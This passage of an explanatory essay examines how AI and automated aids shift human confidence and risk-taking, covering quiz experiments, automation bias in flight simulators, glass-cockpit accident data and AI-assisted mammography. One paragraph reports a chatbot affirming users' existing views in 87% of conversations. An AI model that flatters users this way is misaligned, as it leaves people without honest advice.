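Each of the other three experiments added payments for half of its participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. Study 2 mentioned the payments once and had participants rate their confidence after each question. Study 3 dropped the ratings and repeated the payment rule with every question. Study 4 displayed the AI's answer automatically.

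| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, people with the AI answered more questions, but across the three experiments they were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some must have accepted the AI's wrong answers in place of correct ones they knew or could have worked out. Yet their confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

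Payment reversed some of the loss in accuracy. In Study 3, participants who could lose money consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more questions right. Payment had much less effect on how often people answered "I don't know". It raised the share of declined questions by about six percentage points among people with the AI in Studies 3 and 4, but it also tended to raise the share among people without the AI, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 32 or 33 points. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected the AI to weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no sign that it did. The sums were tiny, though, and larger ones might have more effect.

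### Appetite or false belief?

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people need less certainty before they answer once the AI has given a fluent response, which would be a change in risk appetite. But people would also stop declining to answer if they wrongly believed the AI's answer was right. The confidence ratings in Study 2 help distinguish between these explanations.

A wrong answer costs 10 cents, and declining a question that one would have got right forgoes 10 cents. The earlier formula gives a threshold of p* = 10 / (10 + 10) = 50%, so a person who cares only about the money should decline when the perceived risk of being wrong is above 50%.

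Paid participants with the AI had an average confidence of 73.5. Read as a probability, that is a 26.5% risk of being wrong, which is well below the threshold. At that risk, answering would earn about 4.7 cents a question. But they were right on 17% of the questions and wrong on about 81%, which works out to a loss of about 6.4 cents a question. Participants without the AI lost about 1.3 cents a question.

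A false belief is therefore enough to explain why people stopped saying "I don't know". They perceived less risk, so they did not need to be willing to accept more. If anything, the people without the AI seem more willing to risk being wrong, because they answered 79% of the questions even though their average confidence was 37.7.

This argument relies on averages, and a confidence rating is not quite a probability. People also rated their confidence after answering, when they may have wanted to justify their answers. Asking for the rating seems to have changed behaviour, since people without the AI declined far fewer questions in Study 2 than in the other experiments. A better test would follow Green and Chen's design and take the confidence ratings from a separate group.

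Participants' belief was false but may have been reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on an AI that is nearly always wrong cannot count as sensible delegation, but participants could not have known that the researchers had chosen the questions to defeat the model. When the team tested stronger models, including GPT-5.5, all of them failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Someone used to such models would have had some reason to trust the answer. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

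People can also become more confident just from believing that an AI is helping them. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told some participants that an AI was helping them with word puzzles when it was not. Those participants expected to do better, and after finishing they still believed they had.

Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, looked for the same effect in a card game that measures risk-taking. They told 30 people that a headset was playing an inaudible sound that would sharpen their minds and help them keep track of the losing cards, but it played nothing. Risk-taking rose with the expectation of improvement. This again looks like a change in perceived risk, since people who think they can follow the losing cards expect to hit fewer of them. Participants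 also had little chance to discover their mistake, because the researchers had rigged the game so that losing cards almost never came up, according to *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking*, a summary from the Finnish research institute HIIT.

### When advice leaves behaviour alone or lowers confidence

Trust in an adviser does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

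Participants considered the AI much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and chance could easily explain the differences. The data are only weak evidence that AI advice had no effect, because they also fit the possibility that it lowered donations by several pounds.

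The content of the advice helps to explain the result, because an adviser that adapts to the user's existing view gives the user little reason to change it. When asked directly how to split the money, the model gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

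An AI can also affect giving when its goal is to persuade. In an experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus. The share donated was 14.7 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers. The two donation experiments show when advice changes a choice, but not whether it changes risk appetite, because neither involved a danger to avoid.

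In *Knowing When to Pass* (Elder and colleagues, 2024), participants decided whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games. AI recommendations improved their decisions but had limited impact on how much risk they took.

AI advice can also make people less sure of themselves. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes a 440-person experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Each participant chatted with another player, decided how much money to give that player, and predicted how much the other had given in return. The researchers then showed the participant an estimate labelled as AI, which they had set above or below the participant's prediction. Participants were less confident afterwards, especially those who rejected the estimate.

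This is compatible with the rise in confidence that Marcoccia and colleagues found. Their participants could see the AI's answer before committing to one, and many had no answer of their own. Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had already made a prediction, which the advice always contradicted. An aid may therefore reduce the perceived risk of being wrong when the person has no answer, and increase that perceived risk when it disagrees with a judgement they have already formed.

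The fall in confidence is less certain than the rise because every participant received advice, and being asked to reconsider might lower confidence by itself. Participants also decided how much money to give before they saw the estimate, so the experiment could not show whether doubt would have made them more cautious with the money.

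## Automation bias and risk compensation in the cockpit

Pilots can usually check an automated warning against other evidence, whereas people who asked an AI about obscure film details had little to check its answers against. If an airliner displays an engine-fire message, its gauges and other signals would also reveal a real fire. Psychologists in the 1990s could therefore fake the message, leave the gauges correct and see which of them pilots acted on. They called the failure to check "automation bias".

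Automation bias means following an aid, or waiting for it, instead of checking the available evidence oneself. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), describe it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong cue, such as a false fire message, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because no cue came, as when an engine burns and no alarm sounds. The same errors can occur outside the cockpit, for example when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that software left unmarked or an officer accepts a target that software labelled wrongly.

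Following an aid's mistaken advice is automation bias only when the crew could have checked better evidence and did not. If a warning is right 94 times in 100 and the crew has no means of checking it, trusting it is justified, even though it will be wrong the other six times. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting an aid's advice although it is better than one's own judgement. A pilot who ignores a terrain warning in cloud is probably showing algorithm aversion, but one who ignores the same warning with the runway in plain view may have better evidence than the system.

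Alberdi (2009) argues that calling such errors "over-reliance" can mislead organisations into responding with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes.

### Whether automation bias has a direction

Automation bias pulls decisions towards whatever the aid indicates, which may be the cautious choice or the bold one. Suppose an engine catches fire on 10 of 1,000 flights. A sensitive detector warns of fire on all 10 and also on 50 flights with healthy engines. A less sensitive one warns of fire on 7 of the 10 and on 5 flights with healthy engines.

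If a crew only follows the detector, it will shut down 50 healthy engines and miss no fires with the sensitive detector. With the other, it will shut down five healthy engines and miss three fires. The crew looks cautious about fire in the first aircraft and bold in the second, but the engineer who set the alarm level made that choice, and the crew's own attitude to fire played no part.

Neither error requires a change in risk appetite. Someone who never looks at the gauge has failed to notice the danger rather than accepted it.

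### The simulator experiments

Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, watch a set of gauges and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

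Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct, with aid | Average correct, no aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no announcement | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The "about 6" is calculated by subtraction from the other figures. Participants with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for those without it. They also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. Even so, they did better overall, because the aid helped so much with the other 88 events. On these figures, the aid would do more harm than good only if an error on the 12 exceptional events were at least 1.8 times as harmful as an error on the others, which it might well be in a cockpit.

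The participants underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, and their guess about the accuracy of its instructions was too low by a similar amount. Those who gave higher estimates of how often its instructions were wrong made fewer errors of both kinds, while those who felt that it had taken over the task made more.

Participants with the aid were no better at the joystick task than those without it. Checking less could have been a sensible way to save attention for that task, which never stopped, but it brought no visible benefit there.

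Experienced pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine when a false fire message appeared, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that they had five other indicators of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs leaving the engine running would be safer. In a study by other researchers, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment.

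Shutting down an engine reduces the danger from a fire but increases the risk from lost power. The pilots' behaviour in the simulator implied a lower threshold for shutting down than the rule they gave on the questionnaire. Their answers do not show whether they tolerated less risk of fire in the simulator or simply believed the message.

Alerts also fail in real accidents. In *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, Mumaw reviewed 46 accidents between 1998 and 2014. In the vast majority, either no alert warned of the hazard or the alert did not help the crew enough. A sample of accidents leaves out flights that an alert saved, so it cannot show how often alerts fail.

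In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with six chances to make each type of error. Working in pairs made no difference. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction or telling participants that they must check each one. Teaching them about the two types of error reduced commission errors from an average of 3.8 to 2.6 but had no effect on omission errors. An omission, unlike a wrong instruction, does not prompt a person to check.

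### A preference for acting

In these experiments, the computer's wrong instructions were usually to act when the gauges indicated that no action was needed. People who obeyed may have trusted the computer or simply preferred to act. Skitka separated these explanations by giving 200 students written scenarios. Each scenario presented the computer's message and the gauge readings side by side, along with the reliability of both, so the students did not have to search for the evidence.

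In the aircraft scenario, the computer recommended shutting down one engine while the gauges indicated a problem with the other, so the pilot had to act either way. Participants mostly followed whichever source was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they don't check the gauges, not because they check and discount them. That is plausible, although a student given a page of stated reliabilities has a much easier task than a pilot facing a flashing fire message.

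In the nuclear scenario, the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether a reactor was overheating. Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did, which correspond to a shutdown in 68% and 69% of choices. Participants tended to follow the source that raised the alarm, and did so about equally often for the computer and the gauges.

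Skitka calls this an action bias, but it could also be ordinary caution. If two equally reliable sources disagree, and a fault was as likely as not beforehand, the chance of a fault is 50%. The threshold formula then favours shutting down whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm. Suppose instead that the source reporting the fault is 80% reliable and the other is 90% reliable. On the same assumption the chance of a fault is

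(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 31%,

and shutting down is still the better choice if a miss is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm. Real reactor faults are much rarer than one in two, which weakens the case for acting. But the scenario did not give participants a base rate.

Participants also responded to the consequences of errors as the formula predicts. They preferred shutting down the reactor more strongly when a missed fault could release radioactivity. In a similar scenario about a car, they preferred to stop and turn off the engine in a safe neighbourhood, but had no such preference in a dangerous one, where a needless stop would be worse.

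Automation bias pushes people in whichever direction the aid errs. But someone who does look at conflicting evidence may lean towards acting because of their own view of the harms, and an experiment in which every wrong cue calls for action will record this as deference to the aid.

### Suggested routes around storms

An aid can also shift decisions in one direction without causing obvious errors. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested route-planning software on 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten pilots sketched their own detours around bad weather, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask it for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the remaining ten, it suggested a detour as soon as it detected a problem.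 All the pilots worked through the same four cases.

In the first scenario, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, Illinois. Every pilot went north around it. The computer suggested a route fairly close to the storm, and 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion chose that route. Of the ten who sketched their own routes, only two chose it, while six kept further away. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

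Layton and colleagues considered all of these routes reasonable, but the pilots with suggestions had accepted ones that passed closer to the storm.

The pilots' comments while planning suggest why. When they sketched a route, they had to choose it one leg at a time and zoom in on the point where it turned towards the forecast storm. There they began to ask what would happen if the storm moved further than predicted. Pilots who received a complete route mostly looked at it on the national map and decided that it was fine. The software treated the forecast as certain, and these pilots showed little sign of doubting the forecast. The suggested route probably kept them from noticing a risk, without necessarily making them willing to accept more risk.

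Layton and colleagues designed the third case so that the automatic suggestion would be poor. The suggested route, for a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, passed between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. One of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose it, as did three of those who could ask for suggestions and four of those who received one automatically. With groups this small, chance could easily explain the difference.

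Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion worked out more than one type of route, compared with five of those who sketched, so they were not following the suggestion blindly. Several considered going west, rejected that route because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, and then accepted the computer's suggestion without examining its dangers as closely. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

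Working without suggestions also had drawbacks. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who sketched chose a southern detour that took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than going north. Three of the pilots who sketched had not looked at the winds. In the third case, one pilot sketched a route around the whole storm that used 24% more fuel than the sensible western one.

The last case came closest to a test of risk appetite. The computer's preferred route passed north of an isolated storm near Dallas, but the storm was drifting north-east. Going south was safer, but took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel. Four of the ten pilots in each group without an automatic suggestion went south, compared with two of the ten who received one. Again, the difference could be chance. Layton and colleagues note that pilots could have differed in their beliefs about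 the weather, in how they valued the outcomes, or in their training. Even a clear difference between the groups would not have shown which of these the suggestion had changed.

### Status displays and command displays

The software in that study proposed a course of action, but some cockpit aids only describe the situation. Sarter and Schroeder compared the two kinds in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with ice forming on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, which gives information about the icing and so is close to a prediction, and nine had a command display, which recommends how to respond to it.

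Both the status display and the command display helped pilots when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, particularly with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable. This is probably because pilots with a status display still have to work out the right action, and may notice as they do so that something does not fit. The study measured how well pilots handled the ice, so worse performance does not mean that they had become bolder.

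Most of the aids in these experiments did not use machine learning. Skitka's aid followed a script, and the route planner used optimisation. Icing systems are a partial exception, since the simulator Deters, Dimock and Selig describe for one such system used a neural network to characterise the icing. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the same bias as a danger of newer AI systems and links it to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

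People can easily make the same two errors with AI advisers, but the error rates may differ. Skitka's participants had instruments they knew were always correct. A loan officer or doctor with an AI adviser seldom has such a reliable check, so verifying the advice takes more effort and is less conclusive. Trusting the adviser will therefore be justified more often than it was in the simulator.

### Spending the added safety

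Risk compensation means using the safety that a device provides to take on more risk than before. It can occur even when the device works perfectly, whereas automation bias causes problems when the aid is wrong. A pilot with a good weather display may fly closer to storms, or set off on a day when a pilot without one would stay on the ground.

A pilot who flies closer to storms with a better weather display need not have a greater appetite for risk. Suppose that passing 20 miles from a storm carries a 1% chance of flying into dangerous weather. With a display that shows the storm's edge, the chance is 0.25% at 20 miles and 1% at 10 miles. A pilot who now passes at 10 miles gives up all of the added safety but accepts the same perceived risk as before.

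A pilot who goes to five miles, where the chance is 2%, may be knowingly accepting twice the old risk, which is a change in appetite. Or the pilot may overestimate the display and think the chance is still 1%. Accident counts would be the same in both cases.

Research on weather displays gives some reason to doubt that clearer information makes pilots reckless. *Pilot information requirements for improved in-flight icing decisions* describes a web-based experiment in which 230 pilots made routing decisions using different graphical displays of icing. All the displays led to better decisions than the existing text reports, and those that showed the ice in vertical section were especially effective.

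But this experiment tested how pilots chose routes on flights they were given. The display could help pilots choose better routes and also lead them to accept flights in worse weather. An experiment on risk compensation would have to let pilots decide whether to fly at all, and ask them how dangerous they thought the flight would be.

The route-planning study does not provide the missing evidence, even though some of its pilots passed closer to a storm. All three groups had the same weather displays, so the smaller distance came from the suggested route, not from safer equipment.

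### Light aircraft with glass cockpits

If pilots respond to safer equipment by taking on harder flights, better instruments might not reduce accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could look for this effect when light aircraft switched from dials to computer screens, known as glass cockpits. These mostly present information, and can include moving maps and displays of terrain and traffic. By 2006, more than 90% of new piston-engined light aircraft had them.

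NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) summarises a comparison of single-engine aircraft built over the same five years with either glass cockpits or conventional instruments. Flight Safety Foundation's *No Measurable Improvement* gives the number of aircraft in each group, and Plane & Pilot's *Is Glass Safer?* gives the rates per flight hour. Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training* gives the breakdown of fatal accidents.

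| | Glass cockpit | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 125 | 141 |
| Fatal accidents, 2002–2008 | 39 | 23 |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | 1.03 | 0.43 |

The total accident rates are practically equal, and Trescott reports them swapped between the two groups. The fatal accident rate was more than twice as high with glass cockpits as with conventional ones, but that comparison is based on small numbers and on a survey of flight hours that, according to Plane & Pilot, only 33% of glass-cockpit owners and 24.7% of conventional-cockpit owners answered.

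This pattern would fit risk compensation. The screens might prevent some minor accidents but also lead pilots to fly in cloud or darkness, where accidents are more likely to be fatal. The pilots of the glass-cockpit aircraft that crashed even had more flying experience and higher qualifications than those in the conventional group.

The rival explanation is that the two groups of aircraft were used differently. Flying schools used the conventional aircraft more, and these flew more hours a year but on shorter trips. A larger share of their accidents happened during take-off and landing, when the aircraft is slow and people often survive. Glass-cockpit aircraft made longer trips (96 miles against 25, according to Trescott) and spent more time flying on instruments in poor visibility. The NTSB concluded that these differences had probably influenced the type and severity of the accidents.

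Comparing similar flights removes some of the difference but not all of it. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that both groups had the same low rate of fatal accidents on instructional flights. On personal and business flights, glass-cockpit aircraft still had the higher rate. They also had higher fatal accident rates in both good and poor visibility, and by day and night. But "personal and business" covers a short flight on a clear afternoon as well as a long flight through cloud, so the remaining difference could be due to glass-cockpit aircraft making harder trips.

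Plane & Pilot counters that glass-cockpit aircraft had a fatal rate of 1.65 on personal and business flights, below the 1.89 for such flights across general aviation. This comparison has the opposite flaw, because the wider fleet includes many old aircraft, so a new aircraft could do better than average for reasons unrelated to its screens.

Researchers should adjust for the type of trip if the owners who bought glass cockpits were already planning long flights in cloud, because those trips would distort the comparison. But if pilots made those flights because they had the new screens, the flights are themselves the risk compensation, and adjusting for them would hide it. The accident data don't show which happened. A better test would follow the same pilots before and after new screens were installed in their old aircraft, but the NTSB included only factory-installed displays.

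Glass cockpits can also cause accidents without changing anyone's attitude to risk. The NTSB describes a 2007 accident in New Mexico in which a blockage in an air intake removed the airspeed, altitude and rate of climb from the screen. The same blockage would have affected only the airspeed in a conventional cockpit. The screen showed that the computer handling this data had failed, but not why or whether the pilot could fix it in flight. The NTSB's main response to the study was to recommend better training and information for pilots.

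A larger comparison makes risk compensation look less likely as the main explanation. The Air Safety Institute, part of the pilots' association AOPA, studied about 20,000 piston aircraft delivered between 1996 and 2010. According to Flying's *Glass Cockpits Provide No Safety Benefit, Study Says*, the institute found no fall in accident rates with glass cockpits, and higher accident rates during take-offs, landings and abandoned landings.

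AOPA's *Report compares glass, analog panel safety* notes that most accidents still happened in daylight and good visibility, where a better picture of the surroundings helps least. If pilots were responding to the added safety mainly by flying in worse weather, the extra accidents should have happened in that weather instead. The report suggests that pilots may struggle to read the screens quickly in the busy minutes around landing. The aircraft also differed. Almost all of the newly designed Cirrus models came with glass cockpits, so a simple comparison of glass and analog panels would set them against older designs such as the Cessna Skyhawk.

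## How medical AI moves the threshold for tests and treatment

Accident records leave out the flights that pilots decided not to make, so they only partly show how pilots used safer instruments. Cancer screening records are more complete, because programmes record which women they recall for more tests and cancer registries show which of the others later developed cancer. Researchers can therefore count both misses and false alarms, and test whether AI helps doctors tell sick patients from healthy ones or only makes them more willing to judge a patient sick.

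### Separating accuracy from readiness

Signal detection theory measures each of these using two rates. The hit rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of sick patients whom the reader of a scan calls sick. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy patients whom the reader calls sick, or 100% minus the specificity.

The theory assumes that each scan leaves the reader with an impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of healthy patients form a bell curve, and impressions of sick patients form another of the same width, further up the scale. The reader says "sick" whenever an impression passes a cut-off. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then

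d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)].

The distance between the two curves is d', so a reader with a higher d' is better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. The cut-off's distance from the midpoint between the curves is c, which is positive if the reader is reluctant to call a patient sick and negative if the reader does so readily.

Suppose a radiologist starts using an aid, and hits rise from 80% to 85% while false alarms rise from 10% to 15%. Before the aid, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d' is 2.12 and c is 0.22. With the aid, z(85%) is 1.04 and z(15%) is −1.04, so d' is 2.07 and c is 0. The radiologist finds more disease but has become no better at recognising it, so a report that gave only the hit rate would be misleading.

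The fall in c does not prove that risk appetite changed, because c also depends on how common the reader thinks the disease is. At the cut-off, an impression is e^(d'·c) times as likely to come from a sick patient as from a healthy one. Multiplying this by the odds of disease before the reader looks at the scan gives the odds at which the reader switches to "sick", which is the decision threshold p* in another form:

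p* / (1 − p*) = [b / (1 − b)] × e^(d'·c).

Here b is the share of patients the reader expects to be sick. Without the aid, e^(d'·c) is about 1.6. If the radiologist expects 10% of patients to be sick, the switch comes at odds of 1/9 × 1.6, a perceived risk of about 15%. With the aid, e^(d'·c) is 1. If the radiologist still expects 10% to be sick, the threshold falls to 10%, which means the radiologist has become more cautious about missing disease. But perhaps the aid's warnings convinced the radiologist that 15% of patients are sick, in which case the threshold is still 15%. The hits and false alarms are the same in both cases.

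### Breast screening

Radiologists began using computers to mark suspicious areas on mammograms in the early 2000s. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that those systems produced many false marks. In a large analysis of community practices, they did not improve screening accuracy and made some measures of it worse. Because of this, researchers testing today's deep-learning systems count recalls as well as cancers.

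The best evidence on the newer systems comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read examinations in the top-scoring group and one radiologist read the rest, which cut the number of readings by 44%. For examinations with higher scores, the AI could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists turned on the marks only after looking at the images without them.

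Radiologists recalled 1,110 women in the AI group and found 338 cancers. In a group of almost the same size screened without AI, they recalled 1,027 women and found 262 cancers. The AI group therefore had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers detected, while the number of women recalled who did not have cancer was nearly the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without it. If the radiologists had only lowered their threshold for recall, most of the extra recalls would have been of women without cancer.

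Calculating a hit rate also requires counting the cancers that screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added those found before the next screening or within two years. The hit rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. These rates give a d' of 3.03 with AI and 2.81 without it, so screening with AI was clearly better at telling sick people from healthy ones.

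The same figures give a c of 0.66 with AI and 0.77 without. A lower c suggests greater readiness to say "cancer", but c also falls automatically by half of any rise in d' when the false-alarm rate stays constant. At a base rate of about seven cancers per 1,000 women, these values correspond to recall thresholds of roughly 5% with AI and 6% without. The difference is small and depends on assuming that both bell curves have the same width.

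The radiologists also did not set the threshold entirely by themselves, because the trial protocol required them to recall women whose scores were in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Any small increase in caution about missed cancers may therefore come from the trial's rules. Overall, AI in MASAI helped radiologists find more cancers while recalling healthy women at the same rate, without making the radiologists clearly more cautious or bolder.

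The German screening programme offers a larger but weaker comparison. In Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 119 radiologists read the mammograms of 461,818 women and chose for each examination whether to use AI. After statistical adjustment, the results per 1,000 women were as follows.

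| | With AI | Without AI | Relative difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| Recalls | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |
| Biopsies | 10.4 | 9.6 | +8.2% (−0.4% to +17.6%) |

Chance could explain the differences in recalls and biopsies. The radiologists' freedom to choose their software also distorted the comparison, because some used the AI software to read the examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and then switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the tag and for which radiologists read each examination, but Ciurescu and colleagues still consider this kind of evidence much less certain than evidence from a randomised trial.

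The German data do show how radiologists responded to individual alerts. When a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the area. Radiologists received this alert in 2,233 examinations and changed their assessment in 1,077 (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. A change in what radiologists believed about those images is enough to explain their decisions, and the alerts evidently did not push them to recall women at ever lower risk.

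They rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Whether that was bold or sensible depends on how many of those women turn out to have cancer, which Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine after two to three years of follow-up.

The "normal" tag might have the opposite effect and make radiologists more willing to risk missing a cancer. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may discourage recalls. The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. The programme still recalled 1,905 women in the AI group whose examinations had the tag, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about one in 95, a far lower rate than among recalls in general.

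Results elsewhere are mixed. Ciurescu and colleagues report that recalls fell by about a fifth after a Danish programme and an American practice introduced AI, but rose by 13% after a Spanish programme did. They conclude that the direction seems to depend on where people set the AI's threshold and how they settle disagreements between the AI and the radiologist.

In one British region, for example, the vendor's threshold produced a recall rate of 48.3%. Local calibration cut it to 13.0%, and a software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the rate. As with the cockpit fire detectors, none of these changes required a change in anyone's attitude to the danger.

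### Wrong suggestions, upwards and downwards

When the AI is usually right, following it looks the same as good judgement, so researchers have to include wrong suggestions to see whether doctors defer to it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean greater suspicion of cancer. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from a new AI. According to Sánchez (2026), in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

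| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly. The effect would probably be smaller in a clinic. Sánchez points out that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient depended on these ratings.

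Automation bias can make radiologists either more or less cautious about missing cancer, so the direction of their errors matters more for risk appetite than the number. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow AI suggestions that rated the suspicion of cancer too high. They averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced radiologists. This may be because beginners are more afraid of missing a cancer or less confident in their own reading.

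A smaller mammography experiment suggests that radiologists follow wrong AI suggestions whether these overstate or understate the danger. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, radiologists' average errors matched the AI's in six of the seven breasts for which its suggestion was wrong. Their largest errors were on two breasts, one where the AI greatly overstated the danger and one where it greatly understated it. The one wrong suggestion they resisted overstated the danger. Seven suggestions are too few to show that both kinds of error influence radiologists equally, but there is no sign of a general shift towards caution.

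Studies of other errors support the same reading. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined scans for aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI wrongly marked a healthy vessel, the share of ratings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. The false marks made the less experienced readers more cautious about missing an aneurysm.

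A missing mark can have the reverse effect. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median hit rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. By that measure the readers took a greater risk of missing cancer, but they may not have done so knowingly. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they looked at these cancers less often and for less time. Like the pilots who accepted a ready-made route around a storm, they probably failed to notice the danger. The effects of false marks and missing marks could cancel out in a reader's average c, as opposite shifts can in a bail court, so an experiment has to report the two kinds of scan separately.

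Doctors who get used to AI might search less carefully when it is switched off. Sánchez cites a trial with 685 patients in which doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible growths during the colonoscopy, compared with 40.4% without it. But in a later study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland, the share of colonoscopies without AI that found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics began using AI routinely. The doctors may have come to rely on the marks. However, the study only compared the three months before with the three months after, so a change in the patients could also explain the fall.

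### Ordering CT scans

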